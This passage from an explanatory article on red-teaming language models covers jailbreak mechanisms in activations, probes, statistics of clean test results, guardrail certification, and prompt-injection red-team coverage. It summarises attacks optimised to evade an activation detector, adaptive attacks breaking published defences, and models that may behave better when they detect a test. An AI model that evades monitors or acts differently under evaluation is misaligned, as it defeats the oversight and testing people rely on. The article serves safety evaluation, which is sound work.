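| 32B | 45.6% | 70.9% | 72.5% | 79.1% | 80.8% | 81.3% |

In the 4B model, changing eight dimensions flipped 81.0% of runs, compared with 90.5% for the full replacement. In a separate procedure, changing eight chosen dimensions flipped 85.7% of runs, while an equally large change to a random set of eight flipped 38.1%. The choice of dimensions therefore matters, but even a random choice flipped more than a third of runs.

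The 32B model needed 64 dimensions to pass 80%, the threshold that Wen and colleagues use. But the full replacement reached only 81.3%, and eight dimensions achieved 89% of that maximum, about the same share as in the smaller models. The 64-dimension result therefore doesn't show that the 32B model's mechanism is eight times as complex.

A more serious doubt is that the figure of eight comes from synthetic attacks on one invented assistant, and prompts that resemble one another may produce activations that vary in few directions. On two public collections with more varied wording, even the full replacement flipped only about 12% of runs, although the most influential layers were still late in the network. Replacing a single token's activations also had less effect in reasoning models, agents, and models that use only part of their network for each token. More varied attacks on such systems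 might involve more dimensions.

The experiments include a real case of a many-to-one function. A simple classifier could perfectly separate the disguised attacks from the open ones at every layer, so the network processed them differently from the start. But when Wen and colleagues took the average activations from resisted open attacks and inserted them at layer 30, the model resisted 96.5% of the disguised attacks it had previously obeyed. Inserting average activations from harmless questions made it resist 42.1% of them, and inserting random noise made it resist none. The two visibly different kinds of attack converged on activity that the same replacement could reverse.

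### Probes that fail on new attacks

Other evidence suggests that jailbreaks have less in common. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts from 35 attack methods and ran them on five open models. They then trained probes (small classifiers) to predict from a model's activations at the end of the prompt whether each attempt would succeed.

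The probes were more than 80% accurate for three of the models and at least 70% accurate for the other two when the training data included the same attack methods. Kirch and colleagues then took the ten most successful methods and left one out of training at a time. Average accuracy on the missing method was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. A Mistral model without safety training was the exception. In an earlier version of the paper, Kirch, Field and Casper tested only Gemma 7B, where a linear probe's accuracy fell from 93% on familiar methods to an average of 64% on new ones.

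Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different internal features. If they are right, a mechanism that Wen and colleagues found with two styles of attack might not apply to ten styles.

The toy assistant illustrates another possible explanation. Suppose the only jailbreaks in a probe's training data put their pleases in the first 60 positions. The probe may learn to count the pleases in those positions and ignore the other 40. If a jailbreak uses the last 60 positions instead, the probe counts only 20 pleases and predicts that the jailbreak will fail, although the assistant obeys. The assistant's mechanism is the same in both cases, but the probe has learned to detect a pattern in the prompts instead of that mechanism.

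Real probes could use a similar shortcut, predicting success fairly well just by identifying the attack method. In Gemma 7B, the methods' success rates ranged from a median of 4% to a maximum of 83%, and activations clustered by method. The shortcut would fail on a method left out of training, because Kirch and colleagues balanced each test set so that half of its attempts succeeded. Their main probes also averaged activations over all layers, which mixes early traces of the wording with later activity closer to the decision.

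Poor transfer is therefore consistent with many separate mechanisms or with a single one that the probes did not isolate. Researchers could distinguish these by repeating the replacement experiment of Wen and colleagues on all 35 methods and checking whether the same few dimensions reverse each one.

### What defenders can gain

A developer who can read a model's activations doesn't have to recognise every wording of an attack. Wen and colleagues trained attack detectors at different layers of Qwen3-4B and tested them on attacks with digits in place of some letters. The layer 1 detector caught 13.3% of these, and the layer 24 detector caught all of them. The layer 24 detector also caught every attack in tests of four other disguises.

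When Wen and colleagues used full access to the model to optimise attacks against the layer 24 detector, the share of attacks it caught fell from 100% to 48% at a false alarm rate of 5%. The model still obeyed these attacks. Low dimension makes the activity easier to monitor, but it doesn't stop an attacker from finding prompts that produce the harmful behaviour undetected. Wen and colleagues recommend the detector as an additional signal, not as a defence on its own.

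Developers may also be able to monitor whether a model represents a request as harmful. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes earlier work by Zhao and colleagues, who found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. A jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the activations still represent the request as harmful. A monitor that detects this representation could catch a jailbreak that the model fails to refuse, provided the model has correctly classified the request.

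These methods require access to the model's internals. An outside red team that can only send prompts has to search the set of possible prompts, whatever the dimension of the mechanism behind jailbreaks.

### The missing measurement in prompt space

Salvatore and colleagues estimated the dimension of perceptual manifolds only for images and leave language to future work. They think it likely that, for any given next token, exponentially many gibberish sequences make that token highly probable, but they did not measure this.

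*Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to mapping the prompts that make a model fail. It places each prompt on a square grid of 625 cells, with one axis for how indirectly the prompt makes its request and the other for how much authority it claims. A language model scores the prompt on both. A search of 15,000 queries per model then tries to fill each cell with the most harmful result it can find. A cell counts as a failure if its worst result scores above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

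| Model | Cells filled | Cells that failed | Share of filled cells that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 394 | 370 | 93.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 227 | 146 | 64.3% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 452 | 0 | 0% |

The map has two dimensions because Munshi and colleagues chose two axes, and they list a low-dimensional space among their assumptions. Two prompts in the same cell may have nothing in common beyond similar values on those axes. Since each cell keeps only its worst result, 93.9% is not the share of prompts that fail.

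The map also depends on the search method. On GPT-OSS-20B, a rival method filled 395 cells but found failures in only 73, half as many as the main method. The count of zero failures for GPT-5 Mini depends on the threshold, because its scores averaged 0.47 and never exceeded 0.50. At least 40% of its filled cells must therefore have scored above 0.45, and a threshold of 0.45 would have counted them as failures.

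Several other papers measure something close to the dimension of jailbreaks:

- *Projection-Free Evolution Strategies for Continuous Prompt Search* (2026) estimates an intrinsic dimension from 5,000 random prompts and finds it far below the ambient dimension. But it measures how a model's gradients vary on ordinary language tasks, not which prompts succeed as jailbreaks.
- Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, measure how the internal representations of the tokens within a single prompt spread out. They use the result to tell malicious prompts from harmless ones. *Geometry-Guided Adversarial Prompt Detection via Curvature and Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) also uses a measure of dimension for detection.
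- *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) measures the total probability of harmful replies to a request and takes the highest value over 18 jailbreak templates. This describes how often failures occur, which is closer to probability coverage than to dimension.

To measure the dimension of jailbreaks, researchers would need a distance between prompts under which nearby prompts make the same request, and a sample of successful jailbreaks that doesn't just reflect how they were found. On images, for example, gradient searches that started from noise gave a dimension of about 3,060, mostly because of the noise.

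Padding in prompts could cause the same kind of error. Suppose a jailbreak of the bank's assistant still works when the attacker adds any 500 words of unrelated text. Each added word is a free choice, so the measured dimension would rise by hundreds even though the assistant had only one flaw. Researchers would have to separate the padding from the part of the prompt that makes the attack work before they could use the dimension to estimate how many tests a red team needs.

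## What does it show when a red team finds nothing?

Suppose the bank draws a few hundred prompts at random from those its customers type, and its assistant handles every one correctly. If the assistant fails on a share p of such prompts, the probability that n independent prompts all pass is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

This formula does not include the number of dimensions, so a failing region with two dimensions and one with 3,060 are equally easy to hit if a random prompt is equally likely to land in either. The toy assistant that counts "pleases" has far too many jailbreaks for pointwise coverage, but they make up 2.8% of its possible prompts, so 104 random prompts have a 95% chance of including at least one.

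### The bound for zero failures

An assistant that fails on 1% of prompts has a 0.99²⁹⁹ chance of passing 299 in a row, or just under 5%, and one that fails more often has a smaller chance. A tester who sees 299 clean trials can therefore rule out a failure rate of 1% or more at 95% confidence. The probability that the rate is below 1% isn't necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what the tester knew beforehand.

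| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 |

The number of trials is close to 3/p because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n clean trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

### How far a clean result should shift belief

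Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how much a clean result should change a tester's mind. Kaur compares a risky model, which fails at a rate p, with an acceptable one, which in the main examples fails half as often. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a clean result from the risky model divided by its probability from the acceptable one:

((1 − p) / (1 − p/2))ⁿ.

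The new odds that the model is risky are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If p is 1%, a clean result on 520 prompts lowers the probability that the model is risky from 50% to about 7%. If p is 0.1%, the probability falls only to 44%.

For any number of trials n, there is a failure rate below which a clean result cannot halve the odds. With Kaur's settings, this boundary is about 1.4/n, or 1.4 in 100,000 for a test of 100,000 prompts. The boundary depends on the settings, although Kaur calls the result an impossibility theorem. For the same test, cutting the odds a hundredfold raises the boundary to about 9 in 100,000. If the alternative is a model that never fails, the boundary for halving the odds drops to 0.7 in 100,000. The limit of 100,000 prompts is also an assumption about budgets, and a company that can afford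 ten million lowers the boundary a hundredfold.

Kaur uses how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be to calculate how far the odds that a model is risky must fall. If releasing a risky model would be a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the odds start even, they must fall a hundredfold. That takes 915 clean prompts when p is 1%, and 92,097 when it is 0.01%.

Kaur also compares a clean result with a single observed failure. The table converts Kaur's figures for 520 prompts into changes in the odds.

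| Failure rate of the risky model | Effect of a clean result | Effect of exactly one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14 times towards safety | 6.8 times towards safety |
| 0.5% | 3.7 times towards safety | 1.8 times towards safety |
| 0.1% | 1.3 times towards safety | 1.5 times towards risk |
| 0.01% | 1.03 times towards safety | 1.9 times towards risk |

At a rate of 1%, a clean result and a single failure both point towards safety. The risky model would fail about five times in 520 prompts and the acceptable one between two and three times, so a single failure is fewer than the tester would expect from either. The clean result moves the odds further, and Kaur describes it as outweighing the failure, but the two results point in opposite directions, with the clean one stronger, only when the rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%. Below that range, one failure counts for more than a clean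 result, which soon counts for almost nothing as the rate falls.

A failure that the tester can reproduce also shows that the model can produce the harmful output, but no number of trials without a failure can show that it can't.

### Campaigns that tell models apart

The same formula applies to a skilled red team if a whole campaign counts as one trial. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a campaign breaks 90% of risky models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails to break the bank's assistant, the odds that the assistant is risky fall by a factor of nine, because such campaigns fail to break 10% of risky models and 90% of acceptable ones. A fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to lower the odds as much at a failure rate of 0.1%.

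Another campaign breaks 90% of risky models, the same rate as the more discriminating campaign, but it also breaks 85% of acceptable ones. One failure therefore lowers the odds that a model is risky by only a third, and even five failures lower them less than a single failure of the more discriminating campaign. A team that breaks nearly every model it attacks may be excellent at finding flaws, but its occasional failures don't show much about which models are safe.

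To weigh a clean result, the bank therefore has to know how often the team would find a flaw if there were one. It could plant a known weakness in a copy of the assistant and count how many teams find it. Kaur observes that AI companies often build models with known faults for comparison but almost never report how many teams find those faults. The bank would also have to estimate how often the team breaks acceptable models, which is harder. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, the planted weakness may be easier to find than a real one, and the bank could overestimate how often its red team finds real flaws.

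An expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the reply to the last, has run only one trial. To run a second, someone has to start again without knowledge of the first.

### Trials that are not independent

Even on a fixed list, prompts are often variations on a few templates. Suppose the bank's list has 300 prompts, made by rewording each of 12 templates 25 times. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by

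1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their results. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 300 prompts are worth about 88 independent ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1% to about 3.4%. If all the variations of a template always gave the same result, the list would be worth 12 prompts. Kaur treats this correction as a rough guide and recommends a full statistical model of the correlation for published results.

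Testers also have to specify whether they are counting prompts or replies. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports a test of 328 prompts with five replies to each. Four prompts produced at least one reply that counted as harmful, which puts the share of such prompts between 0.33% and 3.09% at 95% confidence. Users receive individual replies, but the card does not report how many of the 1,640 replies were harmful.

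Kaur's boundary also depends on the number of trials growing in proportion to 1/p. Kaur says the most important open question for the theorems is whether adaptive search can find rare failures with fewer trials, which would move the boundary. Adaptive search can do this on image networks. For the handwritten 7, a guided search finds a failure in about 32 queries, whereas random testing would need 300 million clean trials to rule out a failure rate of one in a hundred million. Kaur suspects that adaptive search may help less with a language model that detects the test and follows a single strategy, because every reply would then reflect the same decision.

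### Forecasting the worst prompt

A language model can give a safe reply to a prompt one time and a harmful reply the next, because it usually chooses its words partly at random. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent five models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. When Llama 3.1 8B gave only its most likely reply, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. With 10,000 randomly sampled replies to each request, 74.0% produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

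These shares may be too high because another model judged the replies. If it wrongly marked one safe reply in 10,000 as harmful, about 63% of completely safe prompts would appear to fail at least once in 10,000 replies. Still, one safe reply to each prompt is weak evidence that the prompts are safe.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) shows how to get more information from a test that finds no failures, by estimating each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A pass/fail test gives the same result for a prompt with a one-in-3,000 chance and one with a one-in-a-billion chance, although the first is a much worse sign.

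They then use extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, to predict the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set of prompts. Let Q(n) be the probability that one prompt in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that, for large n, −ln(−ln Q(n)) rises in a straight line with ln n. They fit this line to the ten highest values in the test and extend it. Every tenfold increase in the number of prompts then divides −ln Q by the same factor. In this invented example, the factor is 2:

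| Number of prompts, n | −ln Q(n) | Highest elicitation probability to expect, Q(n) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 1 in 9 million |
| 1,000 | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13.5% |

A bank that tested 1,000 prompts once each would probably see no failures. Among 100,000 prompts, it should expect one that fails about once in seven replies.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write prompts asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For several versions of Claude, they used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were that close.

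The average error was much larger, a factor of about 50 (1.7 powers of ten). If that average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumes a log-normal distribution. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but misses every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment with sampled replies, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

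The forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts and that attackers do not adapt to the model. The larger sets were also at most a thousand times the size of the tests, whereas a popular assistant may receive billions of prompts.

A forecast based on one set of wordings can fail when the wording changes. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests without trying to make them more effective. For one hateful request, the most effective of 25 rewordings raised Llama 3.1 8B's chance of a harmful reply from about one in 8 million to 28%. Using a random 30% of the reworded requests, they accurately predicted the highest risks in the other 70%. But a test of only the original wordings would not have represented the reworded ones.

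### Estimating rates too low to observe

All of this requires estimating very small probabilities, which is slow with plain sampling. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, say that reliably estimating the probability of a one-in-100,000 event takes about a million samples.

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate the rate of harmful replies from fewer samples. They alter the internal activations of a copy of the model so that it gives harmful replies more often, sample from the copy, and correct the estimate for the change. Suppose 100 of 500 replies from the copy are harmful, and each is 1,000 times less likely to come from the original model. The estimate for the original is 100/500 divided by 1,000, or one in 5,000. In their experiments, this method took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain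 sampling.

Liu and colleagues generate many replies in parallel without using the altered copy, pausing them at intervals. At each pause, they group the unfinished replies by the model's internal activity, then duplicate replies in sparse groups and discard some from crowded ones. Each reply has a weight, which they adjust to keep each group's total the same. The estimate is the total weight of the replies that turn out harmful. It is correct on average however they choose the groups, but a poor choice makes it less precise.

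Both methods estimate the risk for a single prompt. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) instead estimates how often inputs from a stated distribution make a model produce a particular token. The method divides a rare event into a series of more likely steps. A one-in-a-million event might consist of six steps, each with a one-in-ten chance once the previous one has happened. With 1,000 samples for each step, the estimate takes 6,000 samples, while a million samples drawn directly from the distribution would contain only one example of the event on average.

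In this ideal case, the computation needed grows with the logarithm of 1/p instead of with 1/p, the kind of improvement that would move Kaur's boundary. In practice, Parulekar and Liu sample from an approximation to the model's internal activations, which can bias the result, and they tested only small models with one, two or four layers. They also report that earlier methods, which search for rare inputs directly, often find none and return an estimate of zero. That estimate is no better evidence of safety than a clean result from a test that was too short.

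All three methods need access to a model's internals, so its developer can use them, but a red team that can only send prompts cannot.

### Counting failures that occur only once

When testing has found some kinds of failure, the counts contain information about the kinds it has missed. Suppose the bank reviews 1,000 randomly chosen conversations. The assistant makes no mistake in 980, quotes a wrong fee in 11 and gives wrong opening hours in 6. The other three contain three different mistakes, each seen only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next conversation shows something new is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of conversations:

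3/1,000 = 0.3%.

This works because each conversation can be treated as if it came after the other 999. Exactly three of the 1,000 are the only one of their kind, so the last conversation would have been of a new kind 0.3% of the time.

If the red team has found no failures, then no failure has occurred exactly once, and the estimate is zero. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, gets around this by counting other kinds of behaviour as well. The paper is about fuzzing, in which a program runs ordinary software on huge numbers of generated inputs. Böhme counts the different paths that inputs take through the software, as an ecologist would count the species of insect in a forest sample. After 12 hours of fuzzing an image library, 63.6 million inputs had caused no crashes, and 447 paths had occurred exactly once. The estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore 7 in a million.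 After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, 95 paths had occurred exactly once, and the estimate was 0.8 in a million.

A crash would count as a new species, so the chance of one should be no higher than Böhme's estimates of the chance of finding a new species. The rule of three would give a much lower limit after 12 hours, about 0.05 in a million, if the inputs were independent. They are not, because the fuzzer adapts to what it finds, but Böhme's estimates were still reasonably accurate in experiments on six programs. Counting paths also shows whether testing is still uncovering new behaviour.

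Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, apply the same fraction to defect reports from pre-release software testers. They show that the fraction is, on average, at least as high as the true chance that a user encounters a defect the testers missed. In a simulation with 20 equally common defects and 50 reports, the fraction averaged 8.1% and the true chance averaged 7.7%.

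For a single test, though, the fraction is not a reliable upper limit. In the same simulation, it was below the true chance 43% of the time. A guarantee for individual tests has to allow a wide margin. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates one from earlier work by McAllester and Ortiz, which holds for any distribution. With a probability of at least 1 − γ, the estimate from N independent samples is within

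1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/N)

of the truth. For the bank's 1,000 conversations and 95% confidence, this margin is about 16 percentage points, which is far larger than the estimate of 0.3%. The bank would need about 260,000 conversations to reduce it to one point.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas also stress that the reports must record every time a user encounters a defect. In a list with one entry per defect, every defect appears exactly once, so the fraction is 100%. Red teams tend to produce lists like this because they usually look for a different flaw once they have found one. The estimate also applies only to the software as tested. If the bank repairs a fault that used to end conversations early, customers will reach parts of the assistant that no one could test before.

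### When the attacker chooses the prompt

The rule of three, the forecasts and the Good-Turing estimate all describe the source the tester drew inputs from, but an attacker is a different source. If a certain prompt breaks the assistant but only one customer in a billion would type it, the bank can test 300,000 customer prompts and almost certainly not find it, while an attacker who knows the prompt can use it every time.

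Kaur points out that a clean test on one source of prompts places no limit on the failure rate of the other unless some assumption links the two. For example, if attackers are at most K times as likely as customers to send any given prompt, their failure rate is at most K times the customers' rate. After 300,000 clean customer prompts, the limit for customers is one in 100,000, so with K = 1,000 the limit for attackers would be 1%. But suppose an attacker always sends the same 100-token prompt, and each token is about as hard to predict as a choice among ten. A customer would send that prompt with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so K would be at least about 10¹⁰⁰ and the limit would be useless.

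Testing with harmful requests instead of customer prompts does not remove the problem. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark with 9,089 prompts from real users and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the real ones. That is partly intentional, because the benchmarks are supposed to resemble attacks. But as far as Kaur knows, there is no large public collection of real attacks, so nobody can check how closely the benchmarks resemble them.

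*Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) states that the guarantee from fuzzing applies to an attacker whose resources are similar to or less than the tester's and whose fuzzer is no more efficient. The guarantee excludes failures that the tester's fuzzer could never trigger. For example, if a phone app fails only when the battery is low, and the fuzzer cannot simulate a low battery, no amount of fuzzing will reveal the failure.

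### What a proof adds

A proof can cover every point in a region without sampling any, and the region's dimension need not matter much. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) try this approach on guardrail classifiers, separate models that score text for harm and block it if the score is above a threshold.

The classifier first turns a text into a list of d numbers, x₁ to x_d. Its last step computes a weighted sum,

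z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b,

and converts z to a score between 0 and 1 that always rises with z. Kezins and colleagues collect these lists for 10,000 toxic texts and draw a box around them. The lowest score in the box is at a corner, where each x with a positive weight has its smallest value and each x with a negative weight has its largest. If that corner scores above the threshold, so does every other point in the box.

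For example, let z = 2x₁ − x₂, with x₁ between 1 and 3 and x₂ between 0 and 1. The lowest z is 2 × 1 − 1 = 1, which gives a score of 0.73. With a threshold of 0.5, this one calculation certifies the whole box. The work grows linearly with d, while the number of tests needed for pointwise coverage grows exponentially.

None of the boxes passed. Kezins and colleagues trained three classifiers, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, and every configuration of boxes contained points that the classifier would let through. Some of the toxic texts used to build the boxes scored as low as 0.002, so running the classifiers on those texts would have revealed failures without a proof. The boxes also fitted new texts poorly in the largest model, Llama, where a single box contained only 23% of the toxic texts that the team had held back.

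They then replaced the boxes with a mixture of bell curves fitted to the same points and calculated how much of the mixture lies above each of two thresholds. One threshold balances the two kinds of error, and the other is lower and catches all of 100 toxic test texts. The table also shows how many of 100 harmless test texts each threshold would block, calculated from the paper's accuracy figures.

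| Classifier | Harmful mass certified, balanced threshold | Harmless texts blocked | Harmful mass certified, lower threshold | Harmless texts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 90% | 25 | 98% | 83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80% | 3 | 80% | 3 |
| BERT | 55% | 6 | 100% | 59 |

The two thresholds are the same for the Llama classifier. BERT's perfect result comes from a threshold that blocks more than half of harmless texts.

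These percentages describe the fitted curves, and real texts can behave differently. The Llama classifier caught all 100 toxic test texts but has a certified share of 80%, while the GPT-2 classifier caught only 85 at the balanced threshold and has a certified share of 90%. For the Llama classifier, the team had to use curves that ignore correlations between the internal numbers, because fitting curves that include them would have required far more examples.

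The certificate also covers only toxic language, the kind of harm in the examples, so it does not apply to requests about weapons, for instance. When the method finds a failing point, no one can turn it back into text, so the developer doesn't know whether any prompt would reach that point.

For red teaming, the largest gap is that the proof starts at the classifier's last step. An attacker types words, and the earlier layers convert them into the internal numbers that the proof covers. If rewording a toxic text moves it outside the certified region, the certificate no longer applies to it. Closing this gap would require a proof that follows all possible wordings through the whole network. Kezins and colleagues explain that existing methods either take too long on networks this deep or give limits too loose to be useful.

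## How much do red teams cover in practice, and do repairs generalise?

No published study appears to have measured pointwise coverage for a language model, because that would require knowing where all the failing prompts are. Researchers have measured technique coverage instead, and the most detailed figures are for prompt injection.

### Coverage of a written list

*AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) describes AutoPI, an automated red team that works through PIAtlas, a taxonomy of known kinds of prompt injection. The same researchers had published PIAtlas a month earlier in *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026). It classifies attacks by how the planted text is meant to influence the model, and leaves out what the attacker wants and how the text reaches the model. AutoPI's version has six broad classes, such as social engineering and obfuscation, divided into 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques.

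The test scenarios come from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles everyday tasks, such as banking and travel, while exposed to planted text meant to make it do something else. For each scenario, AutoPI has a language model write an attack for every sub-technique and then rework the ones that fail, up to a limit of 529 attempts. A technique counts as covered if an attack using it succeeds in at least one scenario.

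Damianakis and Psounis ran AutoPI and three rival attackers against Qwen3.6-35B, an open model. For the success rates below, each attacker used about the same amount of compute, except AutoDojo, which used about three times as much. The coverage figures come from longer runs.

| Attacker | Scenarios broken | Techniques that worked, of 34 | Sub-techniques that worked, of 132 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, working through the whole list | 42.9% | 31 | 78 |
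| AutoPI, varying one strong attack | 68.2% | 20 | 35 |
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 21 | 38 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 | 48 |
| AutoDojo | 62.2%, without the hardest group of scenarios | 21 | 38 |

AutoPI covered 91% of the techniques when it worked through the whole list, and the best rival covered 65%. The percentage depends on how finely the list divides attacks. The same run covered all six classes but only 59% of the sub-techniques.

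These are shares of the techniques that worked, not of all the techniques tried. AutoPI tried the same list against Claude Haiku 5.5, the most robust model in the study, and only nine of the 34 techniques (26%) worked. Every red team would score zero coverage against a model without weaknesses. The bank can therefore use the measure to rank red teams that attack the same model, but not to judge how thoroughly its assistant has been tested.

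A technique also counts as covered after one success. With 34 techniques and AgentDojo's 949 scenarios, there are 32,266 combinations of scenario and technique. AutoPI succeeded in about 400 scenarios and stopped at the first success in each, so it confirmed at most a few per cent of the combinations. Each combination may have many wordings that work.

AutoPI has an advantage in this comparison because it writes its attacks from the list that the score is based on. As a check, Damianakis and Psounis had another model label the techniques in every attacker's successful attacks from the text alone. With 98 successes per attacker, AutoPI's lead over PIMiner narrowed to 22.9 techniques against 20.4. On a second benchmark, with only 41 scenarios, PIMiner used more techniques than AutoPI for the same number of successes, partly because each of its attacks combined about five.

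### What the list leaves out

The three techniques that never worked in AutoPI's full run each worked for another attacker, so all 34 have worked against Qwen3.6-35B at least once. The attacks have therefore covered the whole list at this level, but the model may have other weaknesses.

Damianakis and Psounis looked for gaps in PIAtlas by comparing it with 1,488 categories from 44 earlier classifications. They found none that required a seventh class, but 709 describe something they deliberately left out, such as the attacker's goal or the route by which the text arrives. They also reviewed 13 real incidents and concluded that the route was the decisive trick in many of them. A red team could cover all 34 techniques and still miss a flaw that depends on the route.

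The fixed attacks in four common agent benchmarks, including AgentDojo, cover much less of the list, using only two to four of the six classes. In a public contest to attack a defended email assistant, 69% of a sample of attempts used obfuscation, compared with 5% of benchmark attacks. A defence can therefore score well on a benchmark without being tested against the attacks that people turn to when it blocks them.

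In PIAtlas, Damianakis and Psounis also conjecture that, with the right representation of attacks, the successful ones would lie in low-dimensional regions, one for each technique. Each region would be dense inside and surrounded by gaps that small changes of wording rarely cross. A red team could then search each region in turn instead of searching everywhere. They say that defining and representing these regions is an open problem.

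Their own test of the idea gave mixed results. They used a language model to turn 4,663 attack templates into lists of numbers and sorted these into 33 groups. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the groups from the best representation scored 0.51 for agreement with the technique labels, compared with 0.40 for grouping the templates by benchmark. They also sorted the templates into ten broader groups. Within a benchmark, two templates with the same techniques landed in the same broader group 98% of the time, and other pairs did so 39% of the time. But across benchmarks, pairs with the same techniques shared a group only 0.3% of the time, compared with 15% for random pairs. The groups therefore depend heavily on each benchmark's style of writing.

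The sorting method always produces the number of groups it is set to, even if the data contain no gaps. A method that detects dense regions separated by gaps found only two groups in the same representation. In two other representations, it found four and 16 groups and left most of the templates ungrouped. The templates were not a sample of successful attacks on any particular model, and the test did not estimate a dimension.

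### High success with narrow coverage

Climbing the Hill broke about twice as many scenarios as AutoPI's full run but covered ten fewer techniques. One technique appeared in more than 99% of its successes. Rewarding an attacker only for success does little to encourage other techniques once one works.

He, Mitra and colleagues (2026) compared two search strategies in *ASPIRE*, an automated red team for agents. They counted each distinct combination of a harmful consequence, a method and a place where the attacker plants text as one vulnerability. The first strategy only followed up candidates from an initial survey of the agent. It succeeded in 45.5% of its tests and found 24 vulnerabilities. The second kept looking for new kinds of failure. It succeeded in 40.0% of its tests but found 81 vulnerabilities. If both ran the same number of tests, the first strategy hit each of its vulnerabilities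 about four times as often on average. Together, the two strategies succeeded in 52.4% of tests and found 96 vulnerabilities.

The 96 vulnerabilities are not comparable with AutoPI's 31 techniques, because each vulnerability is a combination of method, consequence and place. Four methods that each produced four consequences in six places could account for all 96. ASPIRE also reached 98.4% of the tools available to the agents, but that figure measures coverage of tools rather than techniques.

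Defences can look better or worse depending on which figure a tester uses. The success rates in this table come from He, Mitra and colleagues, and the last column comes from the summary of their results in *AUTOPI*.

| Defence around the agent | ASPIRE's success rate | Distinct vulnerabilities removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | – |
| PI-Guard | 42.0% | 12.5% |
| Spotlighting | 45.9% | 7.3% |
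| MELON | 51.0% | 18.8% |

MELON barely changed the success rate, but it removed more vulnerabilities than the other two. None of the three reduced the number of methods that worked.

OpenAI encountered the same narrowing while developing GPT-Red, an attacker that it presented in July 2026. It trained GPT-Red against models that were learning to resist it (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026, *GPT-Red*). In early experiments with a single opponent, the attacker often ended up using only a narrow class of strategies. OpenAI fixed this by training it against many opponents with different strengths, so that it had to find the weaknesses of each. In a run against nine fixed opponents, attacks that worked on one did not always work on the others.

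GPT-Red found working attacks in more scenarios from a public contest than human red teamers had. Wallace and colleagues say people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try. They judged the diversity of its attacks by reading them and gave no coverage figure, so how much coverage improved is unknown.

Even a strong search can miss many failures that a known technique would find. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google DeepMind safety report in which an adaptive attacker with 150 attempts broke 40% of the scenarios in a test of Gemini 3.8 Flash. When the attacker had to use one particular technique, it broke 64%. The unrestricted attacker could have used that technique too, so it missed failures it could have found.

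### Repairs that failed against new attacks

Incomplete coverage matters less if a repair also stops attacks that the red team never found. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, used a lot of compute, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. One of the exceptions was PIGuard, at 71%.

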